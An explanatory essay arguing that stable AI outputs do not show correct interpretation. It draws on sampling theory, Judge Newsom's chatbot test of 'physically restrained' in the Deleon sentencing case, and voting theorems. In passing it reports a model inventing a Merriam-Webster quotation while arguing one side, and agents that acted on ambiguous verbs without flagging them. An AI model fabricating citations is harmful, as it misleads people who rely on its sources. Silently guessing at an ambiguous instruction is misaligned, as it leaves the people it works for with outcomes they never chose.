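# Why stable AI outputs do not show correct interpretation

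## What stability measures and what makes a reading correct

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people also give them tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet, summarising a contract or writing a program. An instruction seldom spells out everything its author wants, so what the model does depends on its reading, meaning how it interprets the instruction, as shown by what it says or does.

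A reading is stable if the model gives it on nearly every attempt. Stability is weak evidence that the reading is correct, because correctness depends on how the answer relates to something outside the model, and asking again only shows whether the model's answers agree with each other. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe a growing set of published methods that use this agreement as a stand-in for correctness.

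### How a model draws an answer

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one; for Claude it comes to about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, from the company that develops Claude. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

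Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The lower the temperature, the more strongly a model favors its highest-scoring word. *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from the database company Neo4j, gives an example with three candidate words. At temperature 1, "spaceman" has a 66.5% chance, "toy" 24.5% and "friend" 9.0%. The chance of "spaceman" rises to 86.7% at 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at 2. It stays the most likely word at every setting because temperature divides all the scores by the same number, which doesn't change their order. At 0.1 a leading word can have a 99.995% chance, so the model appears to have one fixed answer, even though the calculation takes no account of whether that word is right.

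Some variation remains at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of it to server load. A provider processes many users' requests in one batch, the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of hardware-level variation has little effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. It can therefore change which token the software picks when the top candidates are nearly tied, but not when one is far more probable than the rest.

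Users of recent models often cannot change the temperature setting. Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, as Pozo Ramos notes in the reference entry *temperature* (2026). If such a model gives the same reading fifty times in a row, it is still sampling at random, and the reading repeats because the model gives it a much higher probability than the alternatives.

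Those odds come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. In preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank example answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they ranked higher. This makes models far more useful, but it can also reduce the variety of their answers, which is called mode collapse.

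### Resampling and rewording

Resampling means giving a model the identical prompt several times, with some randomness in each answer. Rewording means changing the prompt's form while keeping its meaning. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) matches each to an older procedure from psychological testing. Resampling corresponds to giving a person the same test twice, and rewording corresponds to giving two versions of a test that should be equivalent.

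Resampling measures how concentrated the model's output probabilities are for one exact prompt. The runs have to be independent, so each needs a fresh session. Lin warns about software that stores replies and returns them when the same query is repeated. Such software would make the outputs look perfectly stable because the model would not be generating new answers.

The tester also has to decide what counts as the same reading, because fifty replies can differ in almost every sentence and still share one. Someone has to judge this for prose, but the comparison can be exact for computer programs. Richter and Papadakis treat two programs as one reading if they return the same output on every test input.

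Rewording a question tests whether the model's reading depends on the phrasing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed sampling randomness by having each model always choose its most probable token, so a changed answer points to the changed wording. Keeping the meaning fixed is the hard part. They had a model write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. A model acting as judge then confirmed that both versions asked for the same information, and a separate program checked that each version implied the other. In a human check of about 1,250 pairs, agreement that the two questions asked exactly the same thing ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset. A few pairs may therefore differ in meaning, in which case a changed answer would be appropriate.

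Unclear instructions are harder to paraphrase fairly than factual questions. Replacing "inactive customers" with "lapsed customers", for example, already favors one reading. A fair paraphrase keeps the ambiguous word and varies the rest.

A reading that stays the same when the prompt is reworded has passed a harder test than one that has only stayed the same across repeated runs of one prompt, because it doesn't depend on a particular phrasing. But both tests only compare the model's answers with each other.

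### Variance, bias and a heavy scale

Picture a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many. A person who weighs 70 kilos steps on it and sees 72.0, then 72.1, then 71.9. The scatter of those figures around the scale's own usual figure is its variance. The steady gap of two kilos is its systematic bias, an error that points the same way each time. The average squared error splits neatly into the two:

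$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

If the weighings typically differ from their average by 0.1 kilos, the mean squared error is 4 + 0.01. Averaging a hundred weighings cuts the 0.01 to 0.0001 but leaves the 4 unchanged. Interpretations of an instruction, such as "closed accounts" and "no recent purchases", can't be averaged, so the nearest equivalent is a majority vote over many runs. A vote removes stray answers, but if most runs share an error, the vote returns that error.

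Measurement specialists would call the scale reliable but not valid. A reliable instrument gives similar results under similar conditions, and a valid one measures what its users claim it measures. Lin states that an unreliable instrument cannot be valid. Scattered results therefore count against an instrument, but consistent results only remove one reason to doubt it. Resampling and rewording both test reliability.

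### The mailing list

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI assistant to "remove the inactive customers from the mailing list". Someone runs the instruction fifty times on fresh copies of the list. In 49 runs, the assistant removes everyone who has not bought anything in a year. In the other run, it removes the people who have closed their accounts, which is what the owner meant. The assistant's usual reading appears in 98% of the runs, so its stability is 98%, but the assistant interprets the instruction correctly in only 2% of them.

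Because of this mistake, the list leaves out a loyal customer who buys a present every second Christmas and keeps someone who bought in spring but closed their account last month. A majority vote would not help her, because it would discard the only correct run as noise.

Changing the numbers gives all four combinations of stable or unstable and right or wrong. An unstable case counts as right here if its most frequent reading is correct.

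| | Usual reading right | Usual reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | 49 runs remove closed accounts, 1 removes customers with no purchase in a year | 1 run removes closed accounts, 49 remove customers with no purchase in a year |
| **Unstable** | 30 runs remove closed accounts, 20 remove customers with no purchase in a year | 20 runs remove closed accounts, 30 remove customers with no purchase in a year |

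Repeating an instruction shows an owner whether she is in the top row or the bottom row, but not which column she is in. If she tries it ten times and gets conflicting lists, she knows that some are wrong, because she meant only one thing, and that she should check them. In the top row, she sees near-total agreement in either column. Richter and Papadakis make the same point formally for code. When a model settles on a single reading, nobody can tell the good case from the bad one without an outside check on the answer.

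All four combinations turn up in real tests. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put each question of a multiple-choice knowledge test to a set of models ten times and counted an answer as stable if at least nine of the ten runs agreed. For Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model, at temperature 1.0:

- 78% of questions got a stable right answer
- 16% got a stable wrong answer
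- 2% got unstable answers in which the right choice came out on top
- 4% got unstable answers in which it did not.

About 83% of the stable answers were right, compared with roughly a third of the unstable ones, so stability was some evidence of correctness. But four fifths of the wrong answers were stable, and asking again would not have exposed them. A much smaller model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, was wrong on 36% of questions at the same temperature, but its stable errors covered only 7% of questions, so repetition would have exposed most of its mistakes. These were multiple-choice knowledge questions, and the proportions may not hold for instructions.

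### Three standards of correctness

Calling the model's list wrong assumes a standard of correctness. In the example, that standard is the author's intention. The owner meant closed accounts, so any other list is a mistake. The direct way to check is to ask her, preferably before she sees the output, because people often discover what they care about only when they see a result. Asking is slow, and it works only if she is available and had a definite intention.

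Another standard is what ordinary readers would understand by the words. It suits texts that many people must follow, such as a public notice, where a private intention that nobody could have guessed should carry little weight. To apply it, a researcher gives the instruction to a sample of people and records their readings, which will vary because people differ too. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes people interpreting incomplete instructions from an inconsistent speaker. Some kept to the reading that context favoured but became less confident in it, while others began to vary their readings. The researcher also has to choose whom to ask, because marketing managers might read "inactive" differently from shoppers.

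The third standard is an answer key, a list of correct answers fixed in advance. Most large studies use one because software can score thousands of runs against it in minutes. But a key records somebody's reading. Richter and Papadakis give an example close to the mailing list one. They repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a function that finds the maximum value in a list mixing whole numbers, decimals and text. Each time, the model wrote code that returns the largest number, whether whole or decimal. The benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. Scored against the key, this is a stable error, though a panel of ordinary readers might well have agreed with the model's reading.

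The standards can also give different results for the mailing list. Most readers may take "inactive customers" to mean people who have stopped buying. The model's reading would then match the ordinary understanding but not what the owner intended. Her intention matters most for an assistant acting on her behalf, so the example uses that standard.

A model can also meet a standard by luck. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines five cases in which an AI agent, a model that can act through other software, received an instruction containing a verb, such as "finalize", that had two practical meanings. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of the cases. *AgentAbstain* calls the outcome "safety-by-luck" when a model happened to pick the less risky meaning.

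### Instructions with no single correct reading

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people leave out what seems obvious to them. The remaining words may fit several reasonable readings, though context often settles which one is meant. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of the words, from underspecification, in which the words and the available context together still fail to pick out one reading. If the owner had written about a batch of closed accounts two lines earlier, the word "inactive" would still be ambiguous, but its meaning in the message would be clear.

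Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, offer a way to state what a correct result is when something remains open. They treat a task as a set of constraints, some explicit in the words and others implicit but intended. The correct results are all those that satisfy every constraint of both kinds:

$$[\![T]\!] = \{\, y \in M : c(y) = 1 \ \text{for every } c \in C_{\text{exp}} \cup C_{\text{imp}} \,\}$$

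$M$ is the space of possible results, and $c(y)=1$ means that result $y$ meets constraint $c$. The definition does not require the set to have exactly one member.

The number of correct readings an instruction has depends on its author's state of mind, and Wagner and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. The owner may have a clear intention that she thinks goes without saying. She may be leaving the assistant to choose a sensible cut-off. Or she may be indifferent, because she wants a shorter list to save on postage and either reading will do. If she is indifferent, two runs can produce different lists and both be right, so instability is not a sign of error. Instability counts against an answer when only one of the readings can be the one the author wanted.

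A person making a request may also have preferences she has not discovered yet. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) constructs an extreme case. A manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this was not what was needed but cannot say what was. Over two more exchanges, the manager asks first for a call to the client and then for a short summary for a meeting. Rewording the first request would not have helped, because the manager had not yet decided what to ask for. A model given that request fifty times might produce fifty identical risk analyses, but the manager would not yet have an intention for them to match.

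## A judge's test: thirty chatbot answers about one phrase

American courts usually start from the ordinary meaning of a law's words, which is how ordinary readers would understand them. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, tried to find that meaning by asking three chatbots the same question ten times each. The answers largely agreed, and he took this as a reason to trust them more. He published all thirty in September 2024, so anyone can check what they agreed on.

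### A robbery without contact

Joseph Deleon walked into a convenience store, asked for cigarettes and handed over ten dollars. When the cashier opened the register, Deleon pointed a handgun at him across the counter. The cashier gave him all the cash and then $40 worth of stamps. The robbery took about a minute, and nothing in the record indicates that Deleon touched the cashier.

Federal judges calculate a recommended prison term using the US Sentencing Guidelines, which assign each crime a level. Robbery started at level 20 and went up two levels if "any person was physically restrained" to help the robber commit the crime or escape. The trial judge added the two levels, reasoning that the gun had kept the cashier where he stood. Deleon appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, one of the regional courts just below the Supreme Court.

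Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court in *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon*, upheld the increase because the court's earlier decisions required it. In 1994 the Eleventh Circuit had ruled that a robber physically restrains people by leaving them "no alternative but compliance", which applies to a cashier held at gunpoint.

In a separate opinion, Rosenbaum explained why she would otherwise have reached the opposite result. Dictionaries define "restrain" as to restrict, limit or confine, and "physically" as with regard to the body. A restraint that works only on the victim's mind therefore falls outside the phrase. If the phrase covered such a restraint, the word "physically" would add nothing. The gun frightened the cashier into staying, but it did not bind or confine him or apply any force to his body.

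### Ten questions to each of three chatbots

Newsom agreed with her. He was bothered that no reputable dictionary he knew of defined the whole phrase, because combining the definitions of single words doesn't always work. "White noise", for example, is not a noise that is white. Earlier that year, in Snell v. United Specialty Insurance, he had consulted chatbots about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". This time he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". It replied that the phrase means limiting someone's movement by physical force or a device of some kind, and Claude gave much the same answer.

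Then he asked Claude again and got a slightly different answer. The first had mentioned handcuffs, straps and restraining jackets, while the second mentioned only handcuffs. The substance was the same, but the change worried him. A printed dictionary doesn't change its definitions within a few seconds, and he wondered whether the model accurately predicted how people use the phrase. He later realised that he had asked the second question in the same chat, so the first exchange may have influenced the reply.

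For the main test, Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The replies varied in length and in the examples they gave. By his account, every reply from ChatGPT and Claude contained "physical force", "physical means" or "physical barriers". Gemini's replies did not always use those words, but their examples were of holding, tying and locking people up. Newsom concluded that, in the chatbots' answers, the phrase consistently required tangible force, applied through bodily contact or some device.

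One of his law clerks also put the question to an OpenAI model with the temperature set to zero. The answer matched, contrasting physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics". This run adds less evidence than it may seem to, because it showed only the leading answer from the same kind of probabilities that ordinary runs sample from.

Newsom reasoned that wildly different answers would have suggested a lack of confidence. Because the answers "coalesced around a common core," he could say with more confidence that the model was getting at the "correct" response (his quotation marks). He also came to see the small variations as a merit. If someone asked every speaker of American English what the phrase means, the replies would differ in their details but share a core, which is what he means by ordinary meaning.

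### What the common core leaves open

Newsom asked for a definition. In a footnote he contrasts this with studies that give a model the facts of a case and ask it to decide, for instance, whether anyone was physically restrained. People can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether it covers a robber who stands in a doorway.

The thirty answers don't settle that case. They agree that restraint involves something physical, but they differ on whether blocking someone's path is enough. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking a path as a form of physical restraint, and a person can do that without touching anyone or using a device. None of Gemini's answers mentions it.

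Courts had already reached different results in roughly similar cases. According to Rosenbaum, the First Circuit upheld the two-level increase where armed robbers blocked one victim's path, and the Tenth did so where a robber blocked the doors of a bank. The Fifth refused it where one robber pointed a gun and another stood by the exit. Deleon blocked nobody, so the thirty answers do favor his side. But they agreed about clear cases such as handcuffs, which courts rarely need help deciding.

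### Reliable, but a measure of what?

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, a law review article published in January 2026, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that anyone who interprets law with a language model must close two gaps. To close the one they call the reliability gap, a method has to give consistent results when somebody repeats it or changes a detail that shouldn't matter. A consumer survey that questions one person, with questions the interviewer makes up on the spot, fails because the next such survey would give different results.

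The other is the epistemic gap, which concerns whether the method measures what its users say it does. Their example is a survey that asks a huge number of breakfast-cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is. The result could be perfectly repeatable, but it would still only measure what cereal buyers believe.

Like the bathroom scale that always reads too heavy, such a survey is reliable but not valid. Grimmelmann and colleagues conclude that robustness is necessary for trusting a method but not sufficient. Someone also has to compare the model's answers with an accepted authority on meaning, such as a survey of ordinary readers.

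Newsom's test closes part of the reliability gap because he varied the random draw and the chatbot, but he never varied the wording. The thirty runs don't address the epistemic gap, since they produced only chatbot answers.

One of the article's own tests shows how an answer can be stable for a bad reason. It uses a real dispute over a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date a spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Two scholars had already asked an OpenAI model, which gave "second" a 94.72% probability and "first" 0.68%. When Grimmelmann and colleagues tried a later version of the model, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second".

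They then turned the question into a multiple choice between A and B. GPT-3.5 gave option A a 91% probability when A stood for the first filing, and again when they swapped the options so that A stood for the second. One of the Claude models behaved similarly. A judge who asked GPT-3.5 ten times would have seen about nine matching answers and might have felt reassured, even though the answer depended on the order in which the judge typed the options.

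### A thousand runs about a trampoline

The trampoline question from Snell requires applying the word "landscaping" to a particular case, and the answers varied much more. The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a blog post about a draft article by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, describes putting the question to ChatGPT 100 times. ChatGPT answered some version of yes in 68 runs and no, at least in the traditional sense of "landscaping", in 18. In the other 14, it answered that installing a trampoline could be landscaping under certain conditions.

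Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the Snell questions 1,000 times in each of two wordings. In each run, they asked what "landscaping" means and then asked about the trampoline.

| Wording of the two questions | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" and "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| "whats landscaping mean?" and "is installing a in-ground trampoline landscaping?" | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

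Yes was about 1.6 times as common as no with the judge's wording, but no was more than six times as common as yes with the casual wording. A person might well answer the casual question in a more relaxed tone, but both questions are about the same trampoline.

The margins of error in the table are about three percentage points at most, because a thousand runs measure a model's answers to one wording quite precisely. Changing the wording moved the share of "no" answers by almost 35 points. Another thousand runs of either wording would have narrowed the margins without revealing that shift. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the percentages don't show how a current model would behave. But the design would have the same flaw with any model, because repeating one wording doesn't show the effect of another.

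The same experiments cast doubt on how much a stable definition helps a court. ChatGPT's definitions of "landscaping" looked highly similar from run to run, as Newsom's thirty definitions did. But small differences between them affected the answers that followed. When a definition happened to include the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio of yes to no answers about the trampoline fell by about 30%. A judge who looked only at the definitions would have missed this effect.

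### One model on both sides

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, tested the phrase "physically restrained" on Ministral 8B, a small model that anyone can download. When they asked Newsom's exact question, they got his reading. When they asked what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase in ordinary English, they got six, including a feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically.

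Next they asked the model for the strongest argument that the phrase requires tangible force and, in a new session, for the strongest argument that it doesn't. The argument in favor used the example of police restraining a protester and included a made-up quotation from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The argument against used the example of a child told to stay in their room.

They had set the temperature to 0.1 and fixed the random starting point, so anyone who reruns their prompts should get the same text for both sides of the contradiction.

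This demonstration has limits. Waldon and colleagues took a single sample for each prompt and call the exercise a proof of concept. Their question about "kinds of meanings" assumes that there are several, so it is not a fair paraphrase of Newsom's. A lawyer can also argue either side of a case on request without being confused about which side is right. The demonstration is better evidence that a reading shouldn't be trusted just because the model defends it well, since the model defends the opposite reading fluently too.

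Their own analysis of the phrase is a more serious problem for the thirty answers, because it points out that "restrained" after an adverb can have two senses. A senator whose chairman talks him out of a fight has been verbally restrained, while a verbally restrained baseball pitcher is careful about what he says. Similarly, a physically restrained person may be physically held back by others or may hold back their own movements. A cashier who keeps still at gunpoint arguably fits the second description.

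None of the thirty answers mentions that second sense. If Waldon and colleagues are right that it exists, every chatbot left it out, and repeating the question did not correct the omission. Perhaps few ordinary readers would think of it either, but we would need evidence about readers to know that.

They still reach the same result as Newsom, by looking at the surrounding text. The neighboring clause adds four levels if the robber abducted someone. Abduction is something one person does to another, so restraint probably is too. The Guidelines also define physical restraint by examples, such as "being tied, bound, or locked up". Newsom's question to the chatbots included none of this. Waldon and colleagues advise judges to ask a model for competing arguments that the judges can check, not for a verdict on what a phrase means.

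### The reading that won

Newsom claimed less for his test than his critics' examples might suggest. He called it a little experiment, said models might play an "auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools, and denied that they could bring scientific certainty to interpretation. He voted to uphold Deleon's sentence because precedent required it, so the chatbots' answers did not affect the outcome.

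He also had Rosenbaum's dictionary argument, which supports the same reading and doesn't depend on any chatbot's output, so it provides the outside check that the thirty runs lack. The runs added a little, because the answers could have varied widely, and that would have been a reason to ignore them. Grimmelmann and colleagues ask what Newsom would have done with answers that conflicted with his own view, and his opinion gives no rule for that case.

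Other judges had disagreed about the phrase for decades. Rosenbaum counted at least five circuits that required more than a pointed gun and an order. Four others sided with the Eleventh Circuit, and the Third weighed five factors. These courts applied a legal definition and their own past rulings as well as ordinary English, so the split doesn't prove that ordinary readers find the phrase unclear. Still, a judge who saw only thirty matching answers would have seen no sign of the dispute.

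The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025), which writes the Guidelines, then replaced "physically restrained" with wording that applies the increase if someone's "freedom of movement was restricted through physical contact or confinement". It moved pointing a gun at a specific victim to a separate provision on the use of firearms. In a letter accompanying the new manual, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) explained that the restraint increase no longer applies solely because a robber used a gun to restrict a victim's movement. Under the change, which took effect on November 1, 2025, a robber who did what Deleon did would no longer get the two extra levels for restraint.

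The Commission adopted, in substance, the reading that Newsom and Rosenbaum preferred. That does not make the repeated answers good grounds for it, because the Commission has the power to set the rule and can do so for reasons that have little to do with how people use a phrase. In a summary of the amendment, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) gives uniform application as an aim and refers to public comment and the overlap with the weapons provision. Waldon and colleagues had sent the Commission their argument from context in February 2025.

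If the Commission had instead written the broad rule into the text, the thirty answers from August 2024 would still have been the same, word for word, and would have agreed just as closely. A single match is also weak evidence of how often the method works. Measuring that would require trying the method on many phrases whose meaning is known from other evidence and counting the failures.

### Why courts count consistency at all

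Courts do give weight to consistency when a government agency interprets a law. In the classic case, Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant claimed overtime pay for nights they had spent on call in the company's fire hall. The official in charge of the federal wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that these views did not bind judges but could persuade them. Their weight would depend on how thoroughly the official had considered the question, how valid his reasoning was, how consistent his views were with earlier and later statements, and anything else that made them persuasive.

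Consistency is one of several factors there, and it makes sense as one because an agency that has held a view for twenty years has usually applied it to situations nobody foresaw. The agency has also heard from the businesses and workers who lose by the view, and has come under new officials who may have wanted to drop it. Each of these was a chance to find a mistake. An agency that changes its view whenever a new case makes that convenient gives judges a reason to suspect the view. But officials can also keep a bad interpretation out of habit, which is one reason to examine their reasoning as well.

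Ten runs of a chatbot contain no such chances, because nobody objects between runs and no new facts come in. Newsom opened a fresh chat each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. That was good practice, but it also meant that no run could correct another. The training and the question stay the same, so the answers differ mostly because of the random draw.

The Volokh Conspiracy post on Lee and Egbert's draft makes a similar objection to Newsom's comparison with a survey of every American. It describes repeated answers from one model as "the opinion of the one" and contrasts them with "data from the many". By that standard, Newsom questioned three respondents ten times each. Three models give better evidence than one, although models from different companies can share errors.

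Under Skidmore, an agency loses credibility when it keeps changing its interpretation. A chatbot that changes its reading from run to run should lose some too, at least where only one reading can be right. Skidmore also gives an agency credit for a long-held view, but this doesn't carry over to chatbots, because the credit depends on the view having faced challenges, and running a chatbot again doesn't challenge its reading.

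Judges, too, can repeat an interpretation for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. The Eleventh Circuit read "physically restrained" broadly in 1994, in 2013, in 2023 and again in Deleon's case. All three judges on Deleon's panel thought this reading was wrong, but the court's rules required them to follow the earlier decisions.

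## Probability theory: what repeated answers can prove

Judge Newsom asked each chatbot his question ten times. If he had asked ten thousand times, he would have learned very precisely how often each chatbot gives each answer, but hardly anything more about what "physically restrained" means. Basic probability theory explains why and shows what other evidence would have helped him.

### Averaging

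The bathroom scale's mean squared error was its squared bias plus its variance, and averaging reduced only the variance.

Let $X$ be one weighing, $\mu$ the scale's long-run average and $\theta$ the person's true weight. The error of one weighing has two parts:

$$X-\theta = (X-\mu) + (\mu-\theta)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, $2(X-\mu)(\mu-\theta)$. Over many weighings the cross term averages to zero, because the figures above $\mu$ balance those below it. The average squared error is therefore the squared bias, $(\mu-\theta)^2$, plus the variance, which is the average of $(X-\mu)^2$. Averaging $K$ independent weighings divides the variance by $K$, so the result tends to fall closer to $\mu$, but the bias stays the same.

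With a language model, even the variance shrinks more slowly if the runs are not independent, for example because the provider updates the model partway through. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, gives the effective number of runs as $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred runs reduce the variance only as much as about nine independent runs would.

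### The idea behind voting

Readings can't be averaged, but software can pick the most common one. The best-known method is self-consistency decoding, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model works through a problem step by step many times (40 in their main tests), and the software ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. On a set of grade-school math problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

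The method relies on right answers agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones do. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and it makes sense for arithmetic, where there are endless wrong numbers and a model that makes a mistake at a different step each time will usually reach a different one. An unclear instruction usually has far fewer possible wrong readings. "Inactive customers" has perhaps two or three plausible meanings, so runs that miss the right one will often agree with each other.

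Even in math, a model's wrong answers to the same problem can match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often this happened with two versions of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without written reasoning. On a set of 500 math problems, two wrong answers from the smaller version matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Reasoning raised the match rate for both versions on all five tests. It also made wrong answers less frequent, and the two effects on voting roughly cancelled out.

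### Where the vote ends up

Start with an instruction that has two possible readings, and let $p$ be the chance that a single run gives the right one. If $p$ is above one half, a vote over $K$ independent runs can fail only when at most half of them are right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a random share strays from its expected value, then gives

$$P(\text{vote wrong}) \le e^{-2K(p-1/2)^2}$$

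The chance of a wrong vote therefore falls exponentially as the number of runs grows. At $p = 0.7$, 58 runs are enough to bring it below 1%.

If the right reading has only a 30% chance per run, the wrong one has 70%, and the same formula limits the chance that the vote is right. The exact figures mirror each other:

| Runs in the vote | Vote is right if each run has a 70% chance | Vote is right if each run has a 30% chance |
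|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

On the mailing list, each run had about a 2% chance of getting the right reading, so the chance that at least five of ten runs would get it right was less than one in a million.

In the long run, voting picks the right reading if it is the model's most probable one. With three or more readings, this doesn't require a majority. A right reading with a 40% chance wins against two wrong ones with 30% each, but loses to a single wrong one with 60%. Mouzouni writes that voting fails whenever $p$, the chance of the right reading, is one half or less, but that holds only for two readings.

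Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, state this as a law for any number of answers. Let $m$ be the number of possible answers and $\Delta$ the right answer's lead over its strongest rival. If $\Delta$ is positive,

$$P(\text{vote wrong}) \le (m-1)\,e^{-K\Delta^2/2}$$

If a wrong answer leads the right one by $\gamma$ instead, the chance that the vote is right is at most $e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$. Small leads take many runs to detect. For the 40/30/30 split, it takes about 1,060 runs before the formula guarantees a 99% chance of a right vote.

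The most probable reading can also depend on how the tester sorts the answers. Suppose the tester counts "closed accounts" and "people who cancelled their account" as separate readings, which splits the 40% into two groups of 20%. The two 30% readings are now tied as the most probable, although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

Across a set of questions, adding more votes raises accuracy only up to a ceiling. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) derives this ceiling from the model's distribution of answers. In Mouzouni's tests, going from one run to twenty cut GPT-4.1's error rate on grade-school math from 6.4% to 4.6%. On questions about movie recommendations, the error rate fell only from 24.8% to 24.0%, and all of that gain came with the second run.

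Repeated runs can establish which answer a model favors. Mouzouni's rule is to stop sampling once the top answer's lead is too large to attribute to chance, which cut the number of runs by about half in his tests. But the leading answer can be wrong. Li and Long found that a wrong answer came up more often than the right one on more than a quarter of the problems in a harder math test.

### Condorcet's jury

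In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to support a stronger conclusion. It applies to a jury choosing between two options, where every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right and the votes are statistically independent. Adding jurors then makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough jurors it is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

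If each run had a 77% chance of reading any given instruction correctly, the theorem would make a vote of 25 runs right more than 99.8% of the time. A model that reads 77% of instructions correctly on average may not meet that condition. Suppose each run has a 95% chance of being right on 80 of every 100 instructions and a 5% chance on the other 20. The vote then gets nearly all of the 80 right and nearly all of the 20 wrong, so its accuracy is about 80%, and 25,000 runs would do no better.

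The theorem fails here because its two conditions don't hold at the same time. Runs on any one instruction are independent, but on the 20 hard instructions each run has far less than a 50% chance of being right. Across all the instructions, the model is right more than half the time, but the runs are no longer independent. If one run is wrong, the instruction is probably one of the hard ones, so the other runs are probably wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same tension in human juries. Jurors share evidence, a language and sometimes an overheated room, any of which can lead them to the same mistake.

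In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors won't help, because they all see the same hair. In their model, a growing jury gets closer to the best possible interpretation of the evidence, so its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

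Resampling one model is like polling jurors who have all seen the same evidence, but agreement between runs is weaker support for the answer. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence in the best possible way, and nothing ensures that for a model. Fifty runs share both the prompt, which may be misleading, and the training, which may favor a poor interpretation even of a good prompt.

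Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because identifying the best model required an answer key. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds mathematically that when models tend to err on the same cases, some error remains however large the committee grows.

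### How much a stable answer should change your mind

None of this makes stability worthless as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it is worth:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{stable})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{stable})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{stable}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{stable}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

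The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the model is stable when its reading is right with how often it is stable when its reading is wrong. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and stability is no evidence of whether the reading is right.

Suppose a model's usual reading is right for 70% of instructions, and its answers are stable for 95% of those instructions and 60% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so a stable answer raises the chance that the reading is right from 70% to about 79%.

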